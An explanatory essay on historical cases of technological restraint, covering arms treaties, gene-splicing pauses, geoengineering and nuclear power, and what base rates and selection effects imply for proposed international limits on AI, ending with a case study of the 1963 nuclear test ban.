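# How often states and scientists have restrained dangerous technologies before harm occurred

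## The question and the terms it needs

Technological restraint is the choice of a state, a company or a group of scientists not to build, test, deploy or use a dangerous technology that it has or could acquire. The practice is old. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of past attempts to limit weapons, includes ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows and a 1675 agreement against poisoned bullets. In the twentieth century, states signed treaties on poison gas, nuclear tests, biological weapons, blinding lasers and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments.

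People who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these episodes as precedents, arguing that because humanity has restrained dangerous technologies before, we can expect it to restrain AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, build their case on past success in governing global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists treaties as empirical evidence that states could agree to halt AI development. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an urgent international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

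The fullest version comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. To show that international prohibitions on AI are possible, its organisers cite eight agreements, including the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and ozone, and present all eight as successes. They conclude that "humanity has consistently come together to establish binding rules" when inaction would have been catastrophic.

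A single success is enough to prove that restraint is possible, but to show that it happens consistently, one has to know how often it failed or nobody attempted it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes only the weaker claim. It states that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms to be feasible but do not guarantee that they will work for AI. Precedents have other uses too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use it for concepts, for warnings about what fails, or to make ambitious proposals thinkable. These uses don't require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, but forecasting whether restraint will work for AI requires some resemblance, as well as a count of how often restraint succeeded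 and how often it didn't.

### Base rates and selective lists

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The set, called the reference class, contains the past cases that someone judges similar enough to the new one to be informative.

Suppose that history holds 40 dangerous technologies and that states or scientists restrained 10 of them before anyone came to harm. The base rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. An advocate asked for precedents names eight, all of them successes, so the success rate within that list is 100%. Suppose instead that only two of the 40 had been successes. The advocate names both, and the rate within the list is again 100%. A list of successes gives the same figure for any true rate above zero, so it carries almost no information about the true rate.

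The same point can be put as a formula. Let *r* be the true rate of restraint, *s* the share of successes that people remember and *f* the share of failures that they remember. The rate that they will seem to observe is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When *f* is zero, this equals 1 for any value of *r*. If the true rate is 25%, and people remember 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the apparent rate is 75%.

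Memory can also distort the rate in the other direction. Swapping the two shares, so that people remember most failures and few successes, lowers the apparent rate to about 4%. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), thinks this is roughly our situation. He argues that new weapons and failed treaties are well remembered, while technologies that nobody built are mostly forgotten. His examples include the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb, which was never built, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Both distortions are selection effects, meaning that some kinds of case are more likely than others to be recorded. It is hard to guess in advance which distortion is larger.

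The choice of reference class matters about as much as the count. If 15 of the 40 hypothetical cases were weapons of high military value, and states restrained one of those and nine of the other 25, the base rate would be 7% for the first group and 36% for the second. Two people who agree on every historical fact can therefore give estimates for AI that differ fivefold, because one compares AI to the first group and the other to the second. Even a careful survey sets its reference class by what it excludes. Scharre and Lamberth collect attempts at arms control, so their cases exclude weapons that nobody tried to limit, although they note that states mostly compete in military technology without any limits.

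### Restraint and its forms

Restraint means that an actor does not build, test, deploy or use a technology even though it can, or could become able to. A landlocked country with no shipyards is therefore not showing restraint by lacking submarines. The reason for holding back does not matter, and Maas finds examples of governments doing so because of worry about the risks, treaty commitments, cost and bureaucratic infighting. Some of his candidates are doubtful. He includes the flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for some five thousand years until 1733, but apparently nobody had thought of it before then, so nobody could have declined to use it.

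Many of the technologies in dispute are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. Gene splicing can produce medicines or pathogens, and nuclear fission can be used in power plants or bombs. Drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that states find it harder to agree on restraint when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian applications, and when the technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. But states can restrict one use of a technology and keep the others, as they did when they banned exploding bullets without banning chemistry.

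Agreements differ in what they ask the parties to give up, and the differences matter when someone offers one as a precedent for another.

| Type | What the parties forgo | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Using a weapon in war, though they may own it | Expanding bullets, 1899 |
| Ban on possession | Developing, making and stockpiling it | Chemical weapons, 1993 |
| Ban on deployment | Placing it in certain locations | Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 |
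| Ban on testing | Some or all test explosions | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, 1963 |
| Limit on numbers | Going above a ceiling | Warships, 1922 |
| Export control | Selling the technology or its components to others | Materials for chemical and biological weapons, 1985 |
| Voluntary moratorium | Doing certain work for a time | Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 |
| Tacit restraint | Whatever each side sees the other giving up | Sawback bayonets, First World War |

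The last row refers to a bayonet that Germany issued with a serrated edge for sawing wood, which reportedly caused dreadful wounds. Germany withdrew it without signing any agreement. According to Scharre and Lamberth, it did so after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught carrying one.

Export controls are the weakest kind of precedent for giving up a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth describe several of them as security cartels, in which states that own a weapon agree not to sell it and so keep their lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is a mixed case because it bans possession for most of its members but tolerates it in five for the time being.

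### How far harm had gone

A treaty that states sign after a catastrophe is weak evidence that they will act before one. Each case therefore needs a grade for how far things had gone when the parties agreed:

- **Stage 0, not built.** No state had a military base on the moon when the Outer Space Treaty prohibited them in 1967.
- **Stage 1, built or tested, but nobody harmed by the restrained use.** Armies had developed lasers to blind soldiers, with no confirmed victims in war, when states banned their use in 1995.
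- **Stage 2, limited harm or measured damage.** Scientists had already measured losses of ozone when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.
- **Stage 3, large-scale harm.** Poison gas had killed soldiers throughout the First World War before states renounced it in 1925.

"Before harm" means stage 0 or 1, and a prohibition that states agree at either stage is a pre-emptive ban. The line falls there because advocates fear that harm from AI may be irreversible. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns of such harm, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed it, doubts that people will get a chance to learn from their mistakes. If he is right, the only useful precedents are those in which restraint did not require a disaster first. Gas and nuclear weapons are discouraging examples, since Scharre and Lamberth observe that states did not fully grasp the horror of either until someone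 had used it. Stage 2 is more arguable, because someone who expects a limited and survivable warning from AI first could reasonably count those cases too.

Shaw and colleagues use "anticipatory arms control" to mean restraint at a still earlier stage, before a technology arrives in a form that is already militarised or hard to restrict. That point can come well before anyone is hurt.

The words "by the restrained use" in stage 1 can greatly change a case's grade. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities by 1945, but no state had placed one on the ocean floor when governments banned that in 1971. The seabed ban is therefore graded at stage 0, although the weapon itself is at stage 3. Grading by the restrained use is the fair way to read what the parties agreed, but it makes early restraint look more common, because diplomats can always find an untried use of a terrible weapon to ban.

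Dates matter because a few years can move a case from one stage to another. A treaty has at least two dates, the year states agree on the text and the year it enters into force, once enough of them have ratified it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mixes the two. It dates the Biological Weapons Convention to 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention to 1997, when they took effect, although states had agreed on them in 1972 and 1993, but it dates the Montreal Protocol to 1987, when states signed it.

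The date of agreement suits this purpose better than the date of entry into force. It marks when governments decided, which is what a forecast about AI concerns, whereas domestic politics can delay ratification for years. Dating by entry into force would also exclude treaties that never took effect. For example, states negotiated limits on submarines at Washington in 1921 and 1922 but never completed ratification. Leaving out this failure would inflate the success rate.

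### How the agreements turned out

Four grades cover the ways restraint can turn out. An agreement *held* if the parties have kept to it with at most minor breaches, as with the ban on weapons in Antarctica. It *held with serious violations* if most parties complied but some gravely violated it, as the Syrian government violated the ban on chemical weapons by gassing its own people. It *lapsed or later collapsed* if it restrained the parties for a time and they then left it, let it expire or stopped observing it. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles worked through the end of the Cold War and later collapsed. An agreement *broke down* if the parties did what it forbade once they had strong reason to, as when air forces bombed cities in the Second World War despite a 1907 prohibition.

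These grades follow Scharre and Lamberth's fairly closely, and the cases they call "short lived" generally fall under the third. Any grade is provisional. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth graded the series of treaties limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons as successful. Shaw and colleagues note that the last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. The series now belongs with the lapsed agreements, although it did restrain both countries for years.

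### Agreement, restraint and cause

Advocates and sceptics both tend to conflate three claims: that the parties reached an agreement, that they acted with restraint, and that the agreement caused the restraint. The third is by far the hardest to establish.

Agreement and restraint do not always occur together. The prohibition of 1907 was an agreement that produced no restraint. Human cloning is close to the reverse. PauseAI points out that the United Nations has only a non-binding declaration on it, from 2005, yet some 60 countries have banned it fully or partly and nobody has verified a single cloned human. Scharre and Lamberth count an arms control measure as successful when it restrains what states do, and conclude that its legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds.

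In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that a state's compliance with a treaty does not show that the treaty restrained it. They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties, even with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who learns that one district has cut its orchestra's rehearsals by three-quarters, yet the orchestra makes no more mistakes than another district's. She decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that an orchestra short of practice will choose easier music. States choose their treaties in much the same way, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

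She needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. A country that cheats on a tariff cut gains at once, then suffers while the other side punishes it by raising tariffs again. At an interest rate of 5%, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. States can therefore comply very well with shallow treaties under hardly any enforcement, and their compliance is little evidence of whether a demanding treaty would survive.

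Judging the depth of a restraint requires estimating what would have happened without it, which is difficult. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was new, many observers expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but there are nine. Scharre and Lamberth call the treaty a tremendous success against that forecast. They also say it has done so well because nuclear weapons are difficult to build, which would have limited the number of nuclear-armed states to some extent even without the treaty. PauseAI credits the treaty and related agreements with having avoided nuclear war for decades. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who supports a ban on superintelligent AI, attributes that outcome to "statecraft, luck, and occasionally the narrowest of margins" in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

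Comparing a treaty's members with non-members cannot by itself show that the treaty caused restraint. By 2022 no state that had joined the 2008 convention on cluster munitions had used them since, while Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, all outside it, had. The treaty may explain the difference, but it is equally possible that the states willing to sign were the ones with no plans to use the weapon.

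## Three readings of the historical record

People who know this history disagree about how to read it, and their forecasts depend largely on which reading they accept. Some think restraint is more common than it looks, because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. Others think that rival states rarely hold back, and that when they do, they give up technologies they did not much want. More sceptical readers think the cases differ too much for a count of them to be meaningful.

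### Restraint is commoner than it looks

Maas wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that his survey of technological delay and abandonment contains about 160 candidate cases. He calls them candidates because many need much more investigation, and he says his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective.

His essay for Verfassungsblog groups a sample of the cases by cause. English investors didn't invest in mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. According to Maas, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. Infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons programme and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. Neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because earlier hardware choices drew attention and money to a rival approach.

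In other cases a government considered a technology and then dropped it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. The United States also decided against cruise missiles powered by nuclear ramjets and several schemes for missile defence in space because of worries about risk and treaty commitments. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

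Maas thinks that even a long list of cases is probably an undercount, since governments may have turned down technologies without leaving any public record. Where records survive, later readers may mistake an idea that officials rejected as too dangerous for one that could not have worked.

The survey can show that restraint is not an anomaly, but it can't show how often restraint occurs because it lists only successes. Many of the cases also involve only one country. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, for example, but the internet still spread from the United States. Cases in which one country stopped and others continued offer little reassurance about technologies that could do harm worldwide.

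Some entries may not be cases of restraint. Maas lists early electric cars, which he says had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then lost it as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a reader commenting on the essay, found this deeply implausible and suggested that batteries could not match petrol engines until recently. If he is right, buyers chose the better product. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, describes research that supports neither explanation and points instead to the late development of the electricity grid. After adjusting prices for quality, it found that electric cars were competitive with petrol cars and might have taken 68–79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier. On this account, too, the decline of electric cars was not a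 case of restraint.

Maas anticipates the general form of this objection, and accepts that people abandoned some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But he argues that "it was never viable" is too easy a verdict in hindsight, and that it obscures cases in which the real cause was political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. In "a few cases", he writes, the cause seems to have been concern about risk, treaty commitments, a country's standing or public pressure. Saying there were only a few is a large concession, because an advocate of restraint needs these cases most. Maas still concludes that states and inventors have shown more restraint than one would predict from their interests, and more than people at the time expected.

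### The value forgone

A stronger test is to look for cases where someone with a lot to gain from a technology held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three such cases for *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series from AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI.

His first case is a geoengineering proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would cost $1–10 billion a year, which many governments could afford. Until 2006 a taboo kept scientists from writing about it, and journals carried only one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Researchers have since tried twice to run outdoor experiments, but neither went ahead, and Heninger knew of none under way in March 2023. Most climate scientists oppose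 geoengineering, so funding is scarce, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Large countries then decline to use the technology because too little is known about its risks. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that the opposition is circular, because opponents resist experiments until the method is shown to be safe, which can't be done without experiments.

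Only some countries restrained nuclear power. AI Impacts recounts that regulators in the United States kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to phase it out after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, but France went on to get 70% of its electricity from reactors. American restraint may not last. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), technology firms are now among the main backers of a nuclear revival because they want power for data centres.

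In a human challenge trial, doctors give volunteers an experimental vaccine and deliberately expose them to the disease. The trial takes about two months, whereas in an ordinary trial researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease naturally. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign group found 38,000 people willing to take part, yet researchers ran only one such trial, and that was after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes the delay largely to the incentives of ethics boards, which get blamed when a study they approve goes wrong but get little credit when one succeeds.

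The estimates of what society lost are very large. What any single decision-maker lost is much less clear.

| Technology | Value forgone by society | Gain to someone who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power in the United States | $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity, and about 20,000 lives a year, if it replaced coal | Unclear, because much of the benefit is better public health |
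| Challenge trials for COVID-19 | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives | Perhaps billions of dollars in profit for a vaccine maker |

AI Impacts regards this gap as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It cannot tell whether the temptation across the three cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions by using faster trials to launch a vaccine two months sooner, but the group noted in a later summary that demand was not changing fast, so most of those sales might have come anyway. If the decision-maker stood to gain little, its restraint is weak evidence of how governments or companies behave when they expect to keep most of the benefit.

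The totals in the table are also uncertain. The nuclear figure assumes that a fifth of American electricity moves from coal to reactors that produce it for $20 less per megawatt-hour. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, the financial saving would nearly disappear and the lives saved would fall to about 2,000 a year. For COVID-19, Heninger took an estimate of the pandemic's total harm to the United States, spread it evenly over 25 months, and assumed that challenge trials would have prevented two months of it, which gives 90,000–110,000 American lives saved. When he instead compared monthly deaths before and after vaccination, he got 20,000. Some specialists quoted in Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* doubt that challenge trials were needed, because infection was so common that ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people were feasible.

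Heninger makes the boldest case for the optimistic reading in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. In 1973 American officials forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied only about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulation all but stopped the industry from building for 45 years after 1978, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that construction would nearly stop might have expected a war or an economic collapse. Heninger thinks AI could be restrained in the same way. He also argues that research stopped in one country often does not move abroad, because innovation clusters in a few places that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Countries still building reactors, for example, use designs from before 1970.

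He concedes that bans on frightening technologies do not happen by default, and that the ones that work do so because people made a concerted effort. He also concedes that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping it from spreading once it exists. Most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which are long in politics but are little evidence of whether a technology can be given up permanently.

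### Rivals rarely hold back, and give up little when they do

The strategist Colin Gray reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *House of Cards* (1992), a history of arms control in the twentieth century. Gray argued that arms control has never worked and cannot work, because the more two states want to fight each other, the less either wants to limit its own weapons. Bauer summarises this paradox as arms control being "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Gray said that arms control follows peace, as in the 1920s and the 1990s, when the great powers agreed treaties after their relations had already improved. If he is right, most successful treaties were made when the parties had little to fear from one another.

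His followers add that a country can be worse off with a treaty than without one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that once officials believe negotiation itself improves relations, they start protecting the negotiations, hesitating to call out cheating and observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, traces the mistake to an American belief that patient reasoning can overcome any disagreement.

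Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply Gray's thesis to the United States and China. They believe the two governments want incompatible world orders, and that China favours limits on AI because it would gain from them. They argue that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China also trails in the most advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from anything that slowed the United States. They cite as precedents Germany, which broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet Union, whose record of compliance they call extremely poor.

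They also consider verification close to impossible, because the same AI model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find the same inventory either way. International schemes, they argue, may even spread a technology. Their example is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear materials and expertise, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. They note that an AI model wrote most of the passage containing these last two arguments, working from a conversation with one of them. They propose instead that the United States deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, although they admit that smuggling and cloud services already undermine such controls.

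Versailles is a poor test of whether rivals can agree on limits, because the victors imposed it on a defeated country. It is better evidence about enforcement. As Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, the other parties knew Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the political will to respond, so better inspections would not have saved it.

A deeper problem with Gray's thesis is that its defenders can explain away almost any counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis took them close to nuclear war. A defender of Gray can reply that relations must have improved enough by then. No treaty could count against the thesis unless someone measures hostility independently of whether the two sides signed anything. Cause may also run the other way. The American Academy of Arts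 and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* accepts that good relations make agreements easier, but argues that pursuing restraint can itself create or reinforce good relations. It adds that this is harder now that several unequal nuclear powers are involved instead of two.

Part of the dispute is about what arms control is for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces many quarrels in the field to different assumptions about its ultimate aim. It quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that if the aim is to make war less likely, a theory of arms control needs a theory of what causes war. By that standard, an agreement that leaves a rivalry as bitter as before has failed. It may still have achieved the more modest aim of keeping one weapon off the battlefield, which is the relevant aim for judging whether states can restrain a technology.

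Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is pessimistic, but less so than Gray. He accepts that the Cold War produced real agreements and identifies two conditions that helped make them possible. American and Soviet leaders shared a sense of danger, because they remembered the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis had made them fear a nuclear war. They also agreed that the danger required them to act together. Lewis finds neither condition today for an agreement to stop people using AI to make biological weapons. China has voiced concern about AI as a weapon but seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. Lewis adds that every extra participant makes agreement harder, so he would keep the talks away from the United Nations and would not give companies equal standing with states.

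Like Dodge and Hochberg, Lewis suspects that China might negotiate to slow the United States. He says that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. But his main example is less discouraging than his conclusion. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the Cuban missile crisis. If the crisis did inspire a generation of agreements, then fear of a disaster can sometimes lead to agreements without an actual disaster.

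Lewis also describes biological weapons as easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the side that releases them. He overstates how rarely they have been used, since Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War. Still, if most generals saw little use for such weapons, states gave up little by banning them. This fits Downs and colleagues' point that when states comply well with a treaty, it is often because the treaty demands little. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who also find arms control rare, put more weight on the difficulty of monitoring a rival without exposing its secrets.

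Pessimists can use the same argument to claim much of the optimists' evidence for their own side. If no country stood to gain much from geoengineering on its own, then its absence is another case where decision-makers gave up little by holding back. So the two sides often agree about what happened but disagree about how much anyone wanted the technology they gave up.

### The cases differ too much to count

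Both sides assume that the cases belong in one set. Hatz's review shows that this assumption is hard to maintain even within a single field. The 43 works she examined all compare AI with something nuclear, but some choose the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb, while others choose Cold War treaties, safety rules for power stations, or the law on who pays for an accident. The favourite comparison has also shifted over time, from the scientists of the 1940s towards later inspections and treaties, and Hatz suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

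Two episodes in Hatz's review show what a simple count would miss. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have had countries hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed two decades later, was a relative success. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union saw the earlier plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the later treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Counting one failure and one success would suggest even odds and leave out the change in the balance of power that, on their account, made the difference.

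Judging a single episode can be just as difficult. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace, another researcher in Hatz's review, judges that he had limited or ambiguous success, though his efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. Whether that counts as restraint depends on what secrecy was meant to achieve. Toby Ord, who studied the bomb project that followed, stresses that Soviet spies got through its security anyway. He also warns that we can't directly observe what would have happened otherwise.

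Hatz then lists ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. AI also advances much faster, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced a consensus about its dangers. AI Impacts adds that the two technologies also differ in how much restraint would be enough. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are roughly twice as bad as one, so partial restraint brings a proportional benefit. But if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a regime that worked as well as nuclear regulation might still fail to prevent one.

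These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure, but they apply to pessimists as much as optimists, because nobody can call restraint rare without counting it. A government that refuses to count still has to decide whether a treaty is worth attempting, and it will probably rely on the cases that come to mind most easily, which selection effects distort most. Hatz herself does not reject comparison. A reasonable response is to compare cases that share the features thought to matter, such as military value or ease of inspection, and see whether those features separate the successes from the failures.

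### Where evidence can decide

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that particular cases can help to answer:

- Did governments act on nuclear testing and the ozone layer before anyone came to harm, or did they wait for measured damage? Optimists about AI need examples of early action.
- Did bans on poison gas, air bombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships survive once a war gave states a reason to break them? Gray's thesis implies that they should have collapsed when they were needed most.
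- How much did states want the weapons that they kept out of space and off the seabed, or the lasers that they agreed not to use for blinding soldiers? If they wanted them very little, those bans are poor precedents for a technology on which governments and companies are spending heavily.
- When a treaty gives its members no reliable way to catch cheats, as with biological weapons, how many of them cheat? The Soviet Union did so on a vast scale, but a single violator is compatible with either wide compliance or wide evasion.
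- Can scientists pause their own work, as biologists did with gene splicing, and does the pause outlast the first strong incentive to resume? Geoengineering suggests that a research community can hold a field back for decades, and also that one prominent scientist can end the taboo.

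## Nuclear test bans and the ozone treaty: did restraint come before harm?

The nuclear test ban of 1963 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 are among the precedents that advocates of AI treaties cite most often. Governments agreed to both after damage had begun. By 1963 fallout had made islanders and fishermen ill and had reached children's teeth, and by 1987 scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Both agreements therefore belong at stage 2. The history of the ozone treaty includes one step taken before harm, an American ban on most aerosol sprays in 1978, but the ban cost little and did not solve the problem.

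### Castle Bravo and the road to 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, two to three times what the designers had expected. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) recounts that the authorities evacuated 236 islanders, but left those on Rongelap, 110 miles away, under falling debris for two days. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was 14 miles outside the official danger zone, but the fallout contaminated all 23 of its crew. One died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

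Protests followed around the world, and Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a standstill on testing. America's Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within two months, arguing that the United States was ahead in nuclear technology and that a pause would let the Soviet Union catch up by cheating. American commanders did enlarge the danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles.

Most people received fallout in much smaller doses. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves in the body much like calcium. It settled on pasture, passed through cows into milk, and ended up in growing bones and teeth. In December 1958 a citizens' committee in St. Louis began collecting milk teeth so that scientists could measure the strontium-90 in them. Volunteers gathered almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to Washington University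 in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*. The university's researchers found that strontium-90 levels increased 100-fold across children born between 1945 and 1965, rising and falling with the bomb tests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports a 50-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963.

Negotiators in 1963 could not have known either figure. Children start to lose their milk teeth at about six, so the teeth the laboratory had by then came from children born in the mid-1950s or earlier. The early results worried President Kennedy enough that he telephoned Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the collection, in 1961 (The Week, *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011*). Washington University credits the survey with helping to persuade Kennedy to seek a treaty. But in April 1962 he approved a new series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific.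 According to a note of the meeting where he did so, only Kennedy seemed to think that radiation in milk was a real problem (cited in the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, on arms control).

By then a voluntary pause had failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. A Soviet delegate said that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country could not allow it to keep the lead. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had rejected a moratorium in 1954 to protect that lead.

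### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The negotiators had wanted to ban every test, but underground tests were harder to verify. A bomb that explodes in the air scatters debris that other countries can detect from abroad. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, and in the 1950s seismologists could not always tell the tremor from a small earthquake, so someone might have to visit the site to find out.

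In 1958 experts from the Western and Soviet blocs agreed on the outline of a monitoring network, with 170 to 180 stations on land and ten on ships, plus inspections of suspicious tremors. New data from American underground tests showed that the experts' methods for telling explosions from earthquakes were less reliable than they had thought. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history, describes how the talks then stalled over the number of inspections. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three a year on its territory, because it regarded any more as spying. The United States eventually lowered its demand to seven.

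A misunderstanding made matters worse. Late in 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. The Soviet side came away believing Dean had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy accepting the supposed offer, and Kennedy had to tell him there had been none.

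Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither side's proposed number of inspections came from seismology. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate. A compromise of five would still have left other disputes unresolved, because the two sides disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, what nationality they should be and which tremors would justify a visit. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out all inspections, including the two or three he had previously accepted.

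That left the air, outer space and the sea, where both sides believed they could detect cheating from a distance. In August 1962, Britain and the United States had proposed a ban limited to these three environments, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. This time the three governments agreed on a text within ten days.

The treaty required them to give up little. In August 1963, the month it was signed, American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased after the treaty. Cooperation was shallow, in the terms of Downs and colleagues, because each side could keep developing nuclear weapons by other means. The ban is better understood as a public health measure, and it worked well as one. The three original parties never tested in the atmosphere again, although France and China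 refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

Breaches of the treaty were mostly accidental. It prohibited explosions whose debris crossed a border, but underground tests sometimes cracked the surface and let radioactive material escape. In 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high, exposed 86 workers and spread particles into Canada. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) includes an American document describing a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between the superpowers not to publicise such incidents. The treaty still merits the grade *held* because neither side returned to deliberate atmospheric testing.

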